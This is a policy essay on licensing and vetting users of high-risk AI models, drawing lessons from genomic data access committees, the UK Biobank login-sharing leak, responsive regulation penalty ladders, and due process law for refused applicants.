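*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey of 175 geneticists. Of those who had received data from dbGaP, only 32 per cent found it easy to apply, but three-quarters had their data within five months. The survey is more than a decade old, and these figures exclude applicants who were refused or gave up.

Committees cause only part of the delay in getting data. In *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019), Learned, Durbin and colleagues described their search for data on childhood cancer. They had to find the datasets, get permission, agree to terms, download the files and check their quality, and it took months before they knew whether they could use a dataset.

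Researchers interviewed for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* called applying to restricted databases time-consuming and frustrating. They could get data quickly only from open databases, their own institution or its collaborators, so the system favours scientists with good connections. Security testers who can't wait for a licence to use a restricted AI model could likewise turn to an open-weight one.

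The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) stores data but leaves each decision to the committee responsible for the dataset. Three cancer papers show how much the terms can differ:

| Dataset | Promised response | Permitted use | How long the data are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, Canada | 3–5 business days | One specific project | Flexible |
| Rare adrenal and related tumours, Spain | Two weeks, with a final decision within four | Health, medical or biomedical research | One month |
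| Melanoma | Within eight weeks | Academic cancer research | One year, renewable |

The terms come from *Integrative analysis of KRAS wildtype metastatic pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, *Genomic and immune landscape Of metastatic pheochromocytoma and paraganglioma* and *Multi-modal molecular programs regulate melanoma cell state*. The committees may take longer in practice than the response times they promise. Still, the Canadian committee promises an answer in days, which suggests careful review doesn't have to take months.

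Some of these differences are legitimate, because patients in one study may have agreed to uses that patients in another did not. Others seem to exist only because nobody coordinated the rules. *A FAIR guide for data providers to maximise sharing* reports that institutions in different countries don't coordinate their access standards, which creates a heavy burden for anyone who needs data from several studies. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* reports that partners in a European cancer project found the procedures in different countries unclear and had to consult data owners and lawyers.

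A single AI licensing body would spare testers this duplication, but an applicant whom one committee wrongly refuses can at least try another.

### Could software make the decisions?

The Data Use Ontology, which an international genomics alliance adopted as a standard in 2019, turns the wording of consent forms into machine-readable codes, such as one for health, medical or biomedical research. An applicant chooses codes for her project, and software checks whether they fit the codes on the dataset. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes DUOS, a system that does this and is designed to reach the same decision as a human committee. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built it.

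In 2021 Cabili and colleagues tested DUOS on real requests. They coded 118 of 123 sets of consent limits and all 52 research proposals, and the software agreed with the committee every time. This is good evidence that much of a committee's work is routine. It is only weak evidence that the committee was right, because the software and the committee both relied on the applicant's own description of the project. A dishonest applicant who described a permitted project would get past both.

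Committee members favour software that assists them. In a global survey, 86 per cent said it would help with record-keeping and audits, 71 per cent said it would make reviews more consistent, and 63 per cent said it would make them faster, according to *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*. But the members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation. They doubted that software could judge socially sensitive projects, and one said their committee includes community members partly for this reason. The objection is sound, even though members have an interest in keeping their role, because a project can comply with a consent form and still harm the group it studies.

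*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* proposes splitting the access decision in two. One check confirms a researcher's identity and that she has a suitable role. She can then reuse the result like a library card, so each new request needs only a check on its purpose.

The same split would suit AI. A licensing body could verify a tester's identity and record once, and every developer could accept the result. Someone would still have to check each job, and codes would help less there, because testers nearly always have the same purpose, to break into a system. The reviewer would need to know whether the system's owner agreed, and a signed authorization from the client would be better evidence of that than any description the tester could write.

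### UK Biobank and the borrowed logins

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. It is somewhat like a supervised SRO, because a private body judges the applicants and a public one approves its procedures. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, an ethics committee approved the arrangement in 2021 on condition that UK Biobank followed its vetting process. The approval was due for review in April 2026, but UK Biobank requested and received a six-month extension.

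UK Biobank's vetting is fairly thorough. According to UK Biobank (2026), an institution must have a record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and run the names through sanctions software. The project must be health research in the public interest. The institution then signs a non-negotiable agreement, normally for three years, and reports every year. UK Biobank also compares researchers' published papers with the projects it approved.

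UK Biobank has loosened its check on researchers' purposes. When access began in 2012, researchers got specific data to answer a stated question. From 2016 UK Biobank also allowed exploratory work on broader sets of data, and applications from abroad rose sharply. The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* cites an earlier finding that Chinese applicants came to account for one in five successful applications.

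For the first 12 years, researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data. In 2024 UK Biobank moved nearly all new work to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, because journals require them for publication, but nobody checked whether files labelled as results contained individual records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 related listings. Most offered either summaries that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers.

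One hospital said that a postgraduate who was not on the approved project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed it for sale. Another said that a temporary employee had done the same through a registered researcher's account. The source of the third listing remained unclear. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it could not independently verify what the hospitals told it.

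AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026) reported the government's first account, in which a minister said that three Chinese institutions had legitimately downloaded the data. If the hospitals' later accounts are right, the people who exported it in two of the cases had never been vetted. The committee had approved a genuine project, and others got in through the approved scientists' accounts, so stricter vetting of applicants would not have helped much. Requiring physical security keys, as OpenAI does, would not necessarily prevent this, because people can lend keys to colleagues just as they can share passwords.

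UK Biobank's tools for finding exposed data also failed to detect the listings. An independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. The company that ran the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

The review that followed had five members, including the chair of UK Biobank's Access Committee, and the charity's top lawyer was its secretary. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre defended it for not treating every researcher as a risk, because doing so would have severely restricted the science. The review openly describes what went wrong, including delays in reporting to the board and writing to participants. But people who ran the access system should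 not have been judging it. An AI licensing body could avoid this conflict of interest by having its supervisor investigate serious failures.

### Everyone loses access

UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April. It banned the institutions it had linked to the listings, but every other user could have exploited the same gap. It told 28,582 researchers by email that it expected to reopen in early May. In mid-November it was still waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By December a staged reopening was under way, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited local users to a briefing on it.

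Researchers complained that their projects had stalled and their thesis deadlines were at risk. UK Biobank later extended all projects by six months, according to its *UKB-RAP*. As with Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June, UK Biobank could not separate risky users from the rest quickly enough, and this disrupted honest users' work.

The reopened platform has two-factor authentication, sessions that end after 15 idle minutes, and staff who check files before they leave the platform, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. UK Biobank had estimated that manual checks for all its users would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate them in 2027. Until then it can release only a limited number of results. An AI licensing body that promised to review what its users did, and not just who they were, would face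 the same staffing cost.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The new checks don't cover data that researchers already have. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' records. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies, although their agreements required them to. UK Biobank set out to recall the old downloads (Moran, 2026, *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*). It has the right to audit, but an audit can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a laptop at home.

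Honest researchers also leaked data. Journals often ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists uploaded participants' data with it to GitHub, a website for sharing code. One file listed hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, GeekWeek's summary of a Guardian investigation. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 and got hundreds of code collections removed, but copies survived in other archives.

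The files contained no names, but Guardian journalists, with one volunteer's permission, found a matching record using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, assured participants there was no evidence that any of them had been identified against their will. That may be true, but UK Biobank would rarely learn of such a case, since someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to report it.

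UK Biobank can still put pressure on these researchers mainly because most of them want more data. It kept some of them off the reopened platform until they removed participants' data from their code repositories. Withholding access doesn't put pressure on researchers who already have all the data they need.

### Limits by country

NIH went further in 2025 and barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases. Such a rule is quick and consistent, and it doesn't depend on a committee detecting a lie. If UK Biobank had adopted it, the institutions behind the three listings would have had no access. But the rule would also have excluded about a fifth of the successful applicants, nearly all of whom presumably wanted to do ordinary medical research.

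Britain has preferred guidance to a ban. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) set out how organizations should make genomic data available to approved users. UK Biobank's volunteers had joined on the understanding that researchers around the world could use their data on equal terms, so a ban would have changed what they agreed to.

A country rule also covers only where the applicant works, so it would not stop an approved researcher in Boston from lending a login to a friend in Beijing. For AI access, the case for limits by country is strongest where a government could force a company to hand over its tools, a reason Anthropic once listed for refusing applicants. The case is much weaker for a lone tester, whose nationality is little evidence of her honesty.

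### What a developer can take back

AI developers start from a better position than UK Biobank did in 2012, because they can close an account within minutes and the user keeps no copy of the model.

Closing a user's account doesn't bring back a working exploit or laboratory protocol that the model has already produced, which is the equivalent of the file that the postgraduate exported. UK Biobank's file checks look for individual records, but a security tester's exploit may look just like a criminal's. A developer could instead limit how much new users can do in their first weeks, or require more evidence before the model attacks a named system.

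Cutting off access also works only while the developer hosts the model. If the developer gives a copy to a customer with sensitive networks, or if someone steals the parameters, it has no more control over that copy than UK Biobank has over the 700 institutions that never confirmed deletion. A licensing body that allowed customer copies would need to inspect the customer's systems before the developer handed over the model.

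## How should penalties escalate when a user or a company breaks the rules?

Most rule-breaking doesn't justify closing a user's account. A licensing body needs different penalties for a licensed security tester who keeps probing a client's network the day after her authorization expires and for one who sells her login to an extortionist. It also needs a separate set of penalties for developers that vet their users badly.

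The criminologist John Braithwaite and the law scholar Ian Ayres worked out the best-known approach, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when persuasion fails. This suits everyday misconduct by people the regulator deals with repeatedly, but works much less well when the first offence could be catastrophic.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the fact that governments can't afford enough inspectors. NASD, the forerunner of FINRA, inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside NASD in 1969. Companies can also inspect more thoroughly. At one American drug company's Australian subsidiary, a single government inspector came for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. The company's own inspectors came unannounced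 twice a year, usually three at a time, and stayed for over a week.

But a company that can catch its own offenders may not want to, so enforced self-regulation adds government oversight. Each company writes rules to fit its own business, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company pays for an internal inspection team. Government inspectors mainly check that this team is independent and tough, for instance by counting how many offenders it has disciplined. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The agency can also prosecute violations of the company's rules.

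Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own vetting rules, but no public agency approves or enforces them. A developer could test its vetting the way a drug company manager tested his laboratory in one of Braithwaite's cases. The manager suspected that staff were recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped in some understrength ones to see if they would notice. A developer's inspectors could likewise submit fake applications with forged client references and count how many the reviewers approved. The duty to report cases where inspectors are overruled would matter most when a sales manager wanted to rush a large customer through vetting.

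### Why begin with persuasion?

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addressed an old dispute over whether companies obey only when threatened or can be gently persuaded. It concluded that regulators need both, starting with persuasion.

One reason not to punish every violation is the time it takes. A mine inspectorate that prosecutes them all will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also makes companies look for loopholes, and regulators respond with ever more detailed rules.

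The other reason is that people have different motives. Braithwaite found that some nursing home managers cared only about money, some mainly about their residents, and many about both to varying degrees. Inspectors who treated a conscientious manager as a crook lost her goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Smith, an honest taxpayer who makes a mistake on his return. If the auditor threatens him, he fights, but if the auditor assumes he misunderstood the law, he will probably apologize and pay.

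Friendly inspectors also learn more. Senior nurses and coal mine safety directors often took inspectors aside to point out a problem that head office had refused to fix. A reviewer who politely asks a tester about a strange session might learn that a colleague had borrowed her login. If he suspended her first, she might respond only through a lawyer.

Persuasion alone would fail, though. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the government credibly threatened to punish evaders.

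### Why the threat matters

Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed part of their argument from the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated game. In any one round, a company saves money by cheating a lenient regulator, and a regulator gets better results by policing even a cooperative company strictly. But if the company cheats and the regulator polices strictly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the game repeats, the regulator often does best by playing "tit for tat", which means cooperating until the company cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it once it complies again.

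A regulator needs punishments it can actually use. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever do so, and the stations know this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore arrange sanctions in a "responsive regulation" pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because regulators should use it most. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and permanent loss of the licence. The middle steps also discourage stalling, because a company gains by delaying if it expects endless negotiation.

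Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the penalties at the top of the pyramid, the less often a regulator will have to go beyond persuasion at the bottom. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The country's Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but admit that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency that never uses its powers might be very persuasive, or the industry might have captured it.

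Braithwaite (2005) writes in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that the harshest penalty, the "big stick" at the top, is expensive. Cutting off access to AI could be unusually cheap, because developers only have to close an account.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

Suppose that someone gains an amount G by cheating, that the chance of detection is p, and that the penalty is F. On average the penalty costs the cheat p × F, so it deters a person who cares only about money if

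F > G / p

If a developer saves $1 million by skipping checks on its applicants, and the licensing body detects this 5 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million, to make skipping them unprofitable on average. With a $5 million fine, the expected penalty would be only $250,000, and the developer would gain $750,000 on average.

A large developer could pay a $20 million fine, but a court might think it excessive for a violation that saved $1 million. A small testing firm couldn't pay it. For companies that can't pay a fine, Braithwaite mentions a proposal by the law scholar John Coffee that they issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. A company with five million shares that was fined 10 per cent would issue 500,000 new ones. This wouldn't work for an individual, who has no shares to issue.

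Loss of a licence can deter people who cannot pay a large enough fine, because it takes away their future income. If a testing firm expects to earn $30 million in profit from licensed work, a 5 per cent chance of losing its licence is an expected loss of $1.5 million, more than the $1 million it could gain by cheating. The threat is weaker against a newcomer whose licence is worth $200,000, because the same chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $10,000.

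Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If the licensing body caught half of all cheats, a fine just over $2 million would be enough in the first example. Developers already keep usage records, so better detection may be cheaper than bigger fines. The body could also call a random sample of testers' clients and ask whether they had agreed to the tests.

Stricter rules can also backfire. Braithwaite cites the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that when compliance becomes more expensive and the expected penalty stays the same, more firms cheat. If new vetting requirements doubled what a developer could save by skipping them, the fine would also have to double, to more than $40 million.

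### Two ladders for AI access

FINRA's fines, suspensions and bars already form a rough ladder for brokers. For licensed users of AI, the steps could be:

| Step | What might lead to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A session doesn't match the tester's approved work | A reviewer asks her to explain it and to show the client's authorization |
| Warning | She carried on for a day after the authorization expired | A written warning goes on her file |
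| Closer monitoring | She does it again, or her explanation is unconvincing | Reviewers read samples of her sessions, and she must submit each authorization in advance |
| Reduced tier | She keeps working outside her approved purpose | She loses the offensive tools but keeps the defensive ones |
| Suspension | She refuses to answer, or there is strong evidence of serious misuse | Her access stops while the body investigates |
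| Shared exclusion | The body finds that she knowingly attacked someone without permission | Every developer closes her access |

The developer could handle the first few steps against a tester, since it has the records and can change her settings, but the licensing body should decide on shared exclusion. A tester who behaves well for a year after a minor offence could return to her old tier, but the body should keep a record of the offence. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Ayres and Braithwaite quote, recommends the maxim "Forgive but never forget" for people who deal with each other in separate episodes.

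A developer that vets badly would face different steps:

| Step | What might lead to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reviewers misread one kind of certificate | The body explains the standard |
| Corrective plan | Forged test applications get through | The developer writes a plan with deadlines, and the body approves it |
| Audit | The developer misses the deadlines | An outside auditor rechecks past approvals at the developer's expense |
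| Fine | The developer hid failures or saved money by skipping checks | It pays a fine that reflects its gain and the chance of detection |
| Loss of the right to vet | It keeps approving unsafe users | The licensing body takes over its vetting |

The corrective plan is a small example of enforced self-regulation. The SEC set a precedent for the audit when it persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct.

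Losing the right to vet users is a severe penalty for a developer, but its models stay on the market, so a licensing body could realistically impose it. The body would need reviewers ready to take over, or the developer's honest users would have no one to vet them.

### Who makes sure the regulator climbs the ladder?

A regulator with discretion to escalate penalties can also choose to do nothing. In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors visited regularly, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Both cooperation and regulatory capture develop most easily under these conditions. An AI licensing body that supervised a dozen developers and hired from their laboratories would meet all of them. Regulators can rotate their staff to prevent corruption, but rotation also breaks up the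 relationships that make persuasion work.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute if the regulator won't. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where elected union representatives would accompany the inspector and receive the same reports. Because the group itself might be captured, rival groups should be able to compete for its role. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues more strongly that without a third party, "money power" will capture and corrupt regulation.

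For AI, hospitals, banks or a consumer group could fill this seat in cases against developers, since they would suffer if vetting failed. They would be a poor choice in cases against individual testers, because the likely victims of hacking would have a strong reason to push for exclusion and little reason to care if an honest tester was excluded. An association of testers should therefore also be represented in those cases. Any representative would need to keep the evidence secret, because it might describe flaws that a client hadn't yet fixed.

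Some critics doubt that a third party would help. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a response to *Responsive Regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can influence regulators. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports other worries, including disputes over who represents the public and negotiations that never end. These are good reasons to limit the number of seats and set deadlines, but an outsider is still needed because, with only a dozen developers, a friendly regulator could overlook a great deal without anyone noticing.

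### Has anyone tested it?

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, pointed out that researchers had "rarely" tested responsive regulation theory as a whole, although it drew on a good deal of fieldwork. Most studies cover only one part of the theory.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors with how well the homes later followed the rules. Compliance tended to improve when inspectors expressed clear disapproval but treated managers with respect, and to worsen when they were contemptuous or too tolerant. This supports the advice about tone, but it doesn't show that escalating penalties works, and Braithwaite was testing his own ideas.

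The Australian Taxation Office offers a rough example of a regulator starting near the top of its penalty scale. In the late 1990s it demanded back taxes, interest and penalties from about 42,000 people who had invested in tax-avoidance schemes. Many refused to pay until the office offered easier terms. Kristina Murphy, who surveyed the investors, linked their resistance to a feeling that the office had treated them unfairly. No comparison group received a gentler first letter, so the surveys can't show how much difference one would have made.

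Parker and Nielsen also studied how Australian businesses saw the country's competition regulator. Fear of the regulator had some effect on how businesses managed compliance. Businesses that thought the regulator both strong and fair had better attitudes towards compliance and managed it better, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. But only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as responsive, and businesses that already obey the law may be more inclined to call it fair.

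*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors handled similar cases differently and that obstacles sometimes kept them from using the approach that best suited a case. Businesses also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. A licensing body could have the same trouble, since a tester might read a reviewer's routine query as an accusation. Standard wording and written guidance would help.

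Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied U.S. industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators inspected them heavily and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. This supports leaving the threat implicit. But plants with poor records were less likely to keep their promises, which is a reason not to rely on a careless developer's own plan.

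Braithwaite cites as evidence a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, which found that a mix of measures worked better than any single one. That finding fits the pyramid but doesn't establish that regulators should apply the measures in the order he proposes.

### Problems in practice

Baldwin and Black question whether regulators and companies deal with each other often enough for escalation to work. This would be a small problem with developers, whom a licensing body would deal with constantly, and with testers who use a model every week. It would be a larger problem with an applicant who wants access for a single project and will never need the body's goodwill again.

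They also warn that companies may get confusing signals when several regulators share the work. A tester might get a warning from Anthropic, nothing from OpenAI and a query from the licensing body about the same job. A shared file would reduce this confusion if each developer recorded its warnings there.

Karen Yeung, whose objection they describe, thinks responsive regulation can be unfair because the penalty depends on the offender's cooperation rather than the harm done. A cooperative tester who caused serious damage could get a lighter penalty than an uncooperative one who filed a form late. The ladder for users partly avoids this by linking each step to a kind of conduct. A licensing body could go further by setting a minimum penalty for serious harm and a maximum for paperwork errors, and letting cooperation affect the penalty only within those limits.

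Christine Parker, Nielsen's co-author, described a "compliance trap" in a study of how Australia's competition regulator punished price-fixing. Small fines may not deter companies, so the regulator also needs them to accept that the offence is wrong. If companies and their political allies think the offence is trivial, moral condemnation provokes a backlash, but without it companies treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Most security testers presumably agree that attacking a stranger's network is wrong, but many may see sharing a login with a colleague as harmless. The licensing body would have to explain how borrowed logins led to the UK Biobank listings before it punished anyone heavily for sharing one.

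### When the first offence is a catastrophe

The hardest objection to the ladder is that it depends on learning from small offences, and the worst users may not commit any. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen could behave perfectly through vetting and months of ordinary work, and then misuse the model once. By the time the licensing body sent its first query, he would already have what he needed. Tit for tat also works only if there is another round in which to punish him. He may not care about losing his licence, going to prison or even surviving, in which case no fine would deter him.

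Ayres and Braithwaite concede part of this. They say that persuasion will fail in a one-off encounter with someone who only wants to maximize profit. They also accept that some people don't respond to deterrence and that some crimes are too profitable to deter. In these cases they want the regulator to remove the offender's ability to do harm instead of trying to deter him, for instance by revoking his licence. Baldwin and Black argue that where risks are potentially catastrophic, the right reaction may be "immediate resort to the higher levels" of the pyramid.

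Braithwaite later changed his advice. Regulators should still begin by negotiating, but should then keep negotiating with well-meaning firms, deter calculating ones, and take away the licences of irrational or incompetent ones. This helps with a developer whose vetting is hopeless, because the licensing body can see its record. It does little to stop a patient attacker, who will take care to look like a well-meaning user.

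It is better to separate stopping access from punishing the user. A bank that freezes a card after an odd purchase isn't accusing the customer of anything. A licensing body could likewise require developers to pause access automatically when a user makes certain requests. For example, access could pause if a biologist approved for vaccine work asked how to make a virus spread more easily. A reviewer would then talk to her, and could try to persuade her to follow the rules while the dangerous tools were switched off.

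Pauses would affect many honest users but may still be worthwhile. If a pause costs an honest user $2,000 in lost work and might stop an attack that would do $100 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile on average when more than one alarm in 50,000 is real. If the crime would cost its victim only $20,000, more than one alarm in ten would have to be real, so the body should start with a query for that kind of risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the misuse figures needed for a real calculation. The body would also have to review pauses quickly, or honest users might turn to open-weight models.

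A pause still depends on a warning sign, and there may not be one. Baldwin and Black note that other scholars have proposed relying more on preventive controls, such as screening. For AI, this means stricter vetting for the most dangerous tools and limits on what even approved users can do, such as requiring a second approved person to confirm the riskiest requests.

The body should apply the same caution to developers. A company's first serious vetting failure could let in a terrorist, so the body should test the company's vetting with forged applications before authorizing it to vet users. Penalties may also need to escalate differently for cyber and biological tools, because a victim can often repair a hacked network, although at great cost, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. The body could reasonably begin with a query when a security tester's session looks odd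 and with a pause when a biologist's does.

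## What is owed to a person who is refused access?

Even careful vetting will turn away some honest people. In the United States a private company owes them very little, so a security tester who is refused access may never learn whether the developer doubted her identity, clients or skill. A licensing body modelled on FINRA would owe her much more, because Congress requires FINRA to give reasons and a hearing, and lets the SEC overturn its refusals.

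### Why the Constitution rarely helps

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court described this rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) as a constraint on "governmental decisions". A company that rejects an application is not the government, and courts have generally taken the same view of FINRA.

There are exceptions. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, because Congress had created it and the government appointed most of its board. An AI licensing body set up that way would probably owe its applicants constitutional due process. The government can also be responsible for a decision that it forced a private company to make. Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government, so an organization might have a claim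 if it could prove that an official had ordered its rejection, though this would be hard to prove if it were not told why it was rejected.

Even against a government, a first-time applicant has a weaker claim than someone who loses a licence she already holds. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court required a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which is more than a hope. A statute saying that the body "shall" license every tester who meets published criteria would probably create an entitlement, while one saying that it "may" probably would not.

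### The rights that Congress wrote for FINRA

Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA must tell a person the specific grounds on which it might refuse her, hear her answer and keep a record. If it still refuses, it must state the grounds in writing. These duties apply to decisions about membership, and also when FINRA bars a person from services offered by FINRA "or a member thereof". This last case fits the tester well, since she would be an outsider asking for a service sold by a member, the developer.

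In urgent cases, FINRA may cut off a non-member's access to its services before holding a hearing. It can do this if the person doesn't qualify for access and can't safely be allowed to keep it, but it must then promptly offer a hearing. An AI body could use the same rule for automatic pauses.

FINRA must also report each refusal to the SEC, and the person has 30 days to ask for a review. The SEC must then decide whether the grounds "exist in fact", whether FINRA followed its own rules, and whether those rules serve the purposes of the Act. If the refusal fails on any of these points, or burdens competition unnecessarily, the U.S. Code requires the SEC to order FINRA to grant access.

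The refusal stands during the review unless the SEC suspends it, and the hearing may consist only of reading the file. These provisions set no deadline for the SEC's decision, so a tester could win long after her client had hired someone else.

### Silver's telephone wires

Before the SEC could review such refusals by stock exchanges, an outsider had to rely on antitrust law. *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1963, concerned Harold Silver, who ran two small securities firms in Dallas. Neither firm belonged to the exchange, but several member firms had connected him to their traders by private telephone wire, which he needed to get prices quickly.

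In February 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him, without warning him first. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and officials told him their policy was not to disclose reasons. He said one of his firms soon stopped operating.

Competitors who agree to cut off another business normally break antitrust law. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange argued that its legal duty to regulate its members excused it for cutting off Silver. The Supreme Court held that the duty could not justify this when the exchange had not told Silver the charges or let him answer them. The Court did not decide whether the exchange's suspicions about him were right.

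The exchange had objected that giving reasons would expose its informants to defamation suits. The Court answered that the law already protects many such statements and that the exchange could hold its hearings in private. It also found that the requirement would add little burden, because the exchange already gave hearings to members accused of wrongdoing. The majority expected that an outsider's explanation would often weaken one-sided information.

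Dissenting in *Silver*, Justice Potter Stewart objected that a swindler could collect triple damages from an exchange that had rightly disconnected him, only because it had not held a hearing. This is a drawback of making a missing hearing unlawful in itself, and a good reason for the usual remedy to be a new hearing rather than a large payment.

*Silver* is also weaker now than it looks. The Court said that the case would have been different if the SEC could review the exchange's decision, and Congress gave the SEC that power in 1975. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court added that a group does not violate antitrust law merely by expelling a member without fair procedure. *Silver* would matter most if developers agreed to exclude the same users without a statute authorizing the agreement or a supervisor overseeing it, since a single developer's refusal is not collective.

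### California and the European Union

California's courts have developed a right to fair procedure that applies to some private bodies. Dr Pinsker, an orthodontist, sued after professional societies refused to admit him. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that such a society must tell an applicant why it proposes to reject him and give him a fair chance to respond, though not necessarily a formal hearing. The rule behind the rejection must also be reasonable.

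The California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2000) extended the right to fair procedure to doctors whom an insurer removed from its list of preferred providers. Louis Potvin's contract let either side end it at any time, with or without cause, but the right overrides such a clause, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co*. That could matter to a user whose access OpenAI ends in its "sole discretion".

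But the right applies only to an insurer with "power so substantial" that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise, according to *State supreme court rules doctor termination illegal*, a report on the decision. The California Supreme Court split four to three even on this limited right. A tester turned away by one developer could often use another's model, so she probably could not claim the right. If every developer had to exclude her, she would have a much better case, though courts might still refuse to extend the doctrine. In 2008 a California appeals court declined to apply it to a film producer whom the Producers Guild had denied a credit.

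Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain why it has restricted a user's content, payments or account because of what she posted. Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free complaints system that doesn't rely on software alone. Article 21 lets users take disputes to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days, though its decisions aren't binding. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

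These rules fit AI access poorly, because an online platform spreads its users' information to the public and a private session with a model does not. If a developer counted as a hosting service, Article 17 might help a user whose account it closed because of her prompts. It would not help a new applicant, because refusing her a higher tier does not restrict anything she already had.

| | Securities Exchange Act | California fair procedure | EU Digital Services Act |
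|---|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Anyone FINRA bars from membership or a member's services | People shut out by a private body with great economic power | Users whose content or account a service restricts |
| Reasons | Specific grounds, in writing | Reasons for the proposed decision | A clear statement of reasons |
| Chance to answer | A hearing, sometimes on paper | A fair chance to respond, sometimes on paper | A complaint, on larger platforms |
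| Outside check | The SEC, then the courts | The courts | A dispute body, or the courts |
| Remedy | An order to grant access | Damages or a court order | Restored access, or damages through the courts |

### How much procedure is enough?

The test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* can help decide which safeguards are worth having, even for a body that the Constitution doesn't bind. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have held a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors: how much he stood to lose; how likely the existing procedure was to lead to a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk; and how much that safeguard would burden the government, including its expense and any harm to the government's work.

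The Court ruled against Eldridge. The agency had already told him why it meant to stop his payments and let him reply in writing. It relied mainly on medical reports, which the Court thought fairly reliable, and it would repay him if he won later. The Court acknowledged that a wrongly rejected claimant might wait more than a year for a final decision, and counted the length of the wait as part of the harm.

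The tester stands to lose income. She can still work with other tools, so she is better off than someone who loses welfare payments and can't buy food. But nobody will repay her for the clients she loses while she waits, so delay is worse for her than it was for Eldridge.

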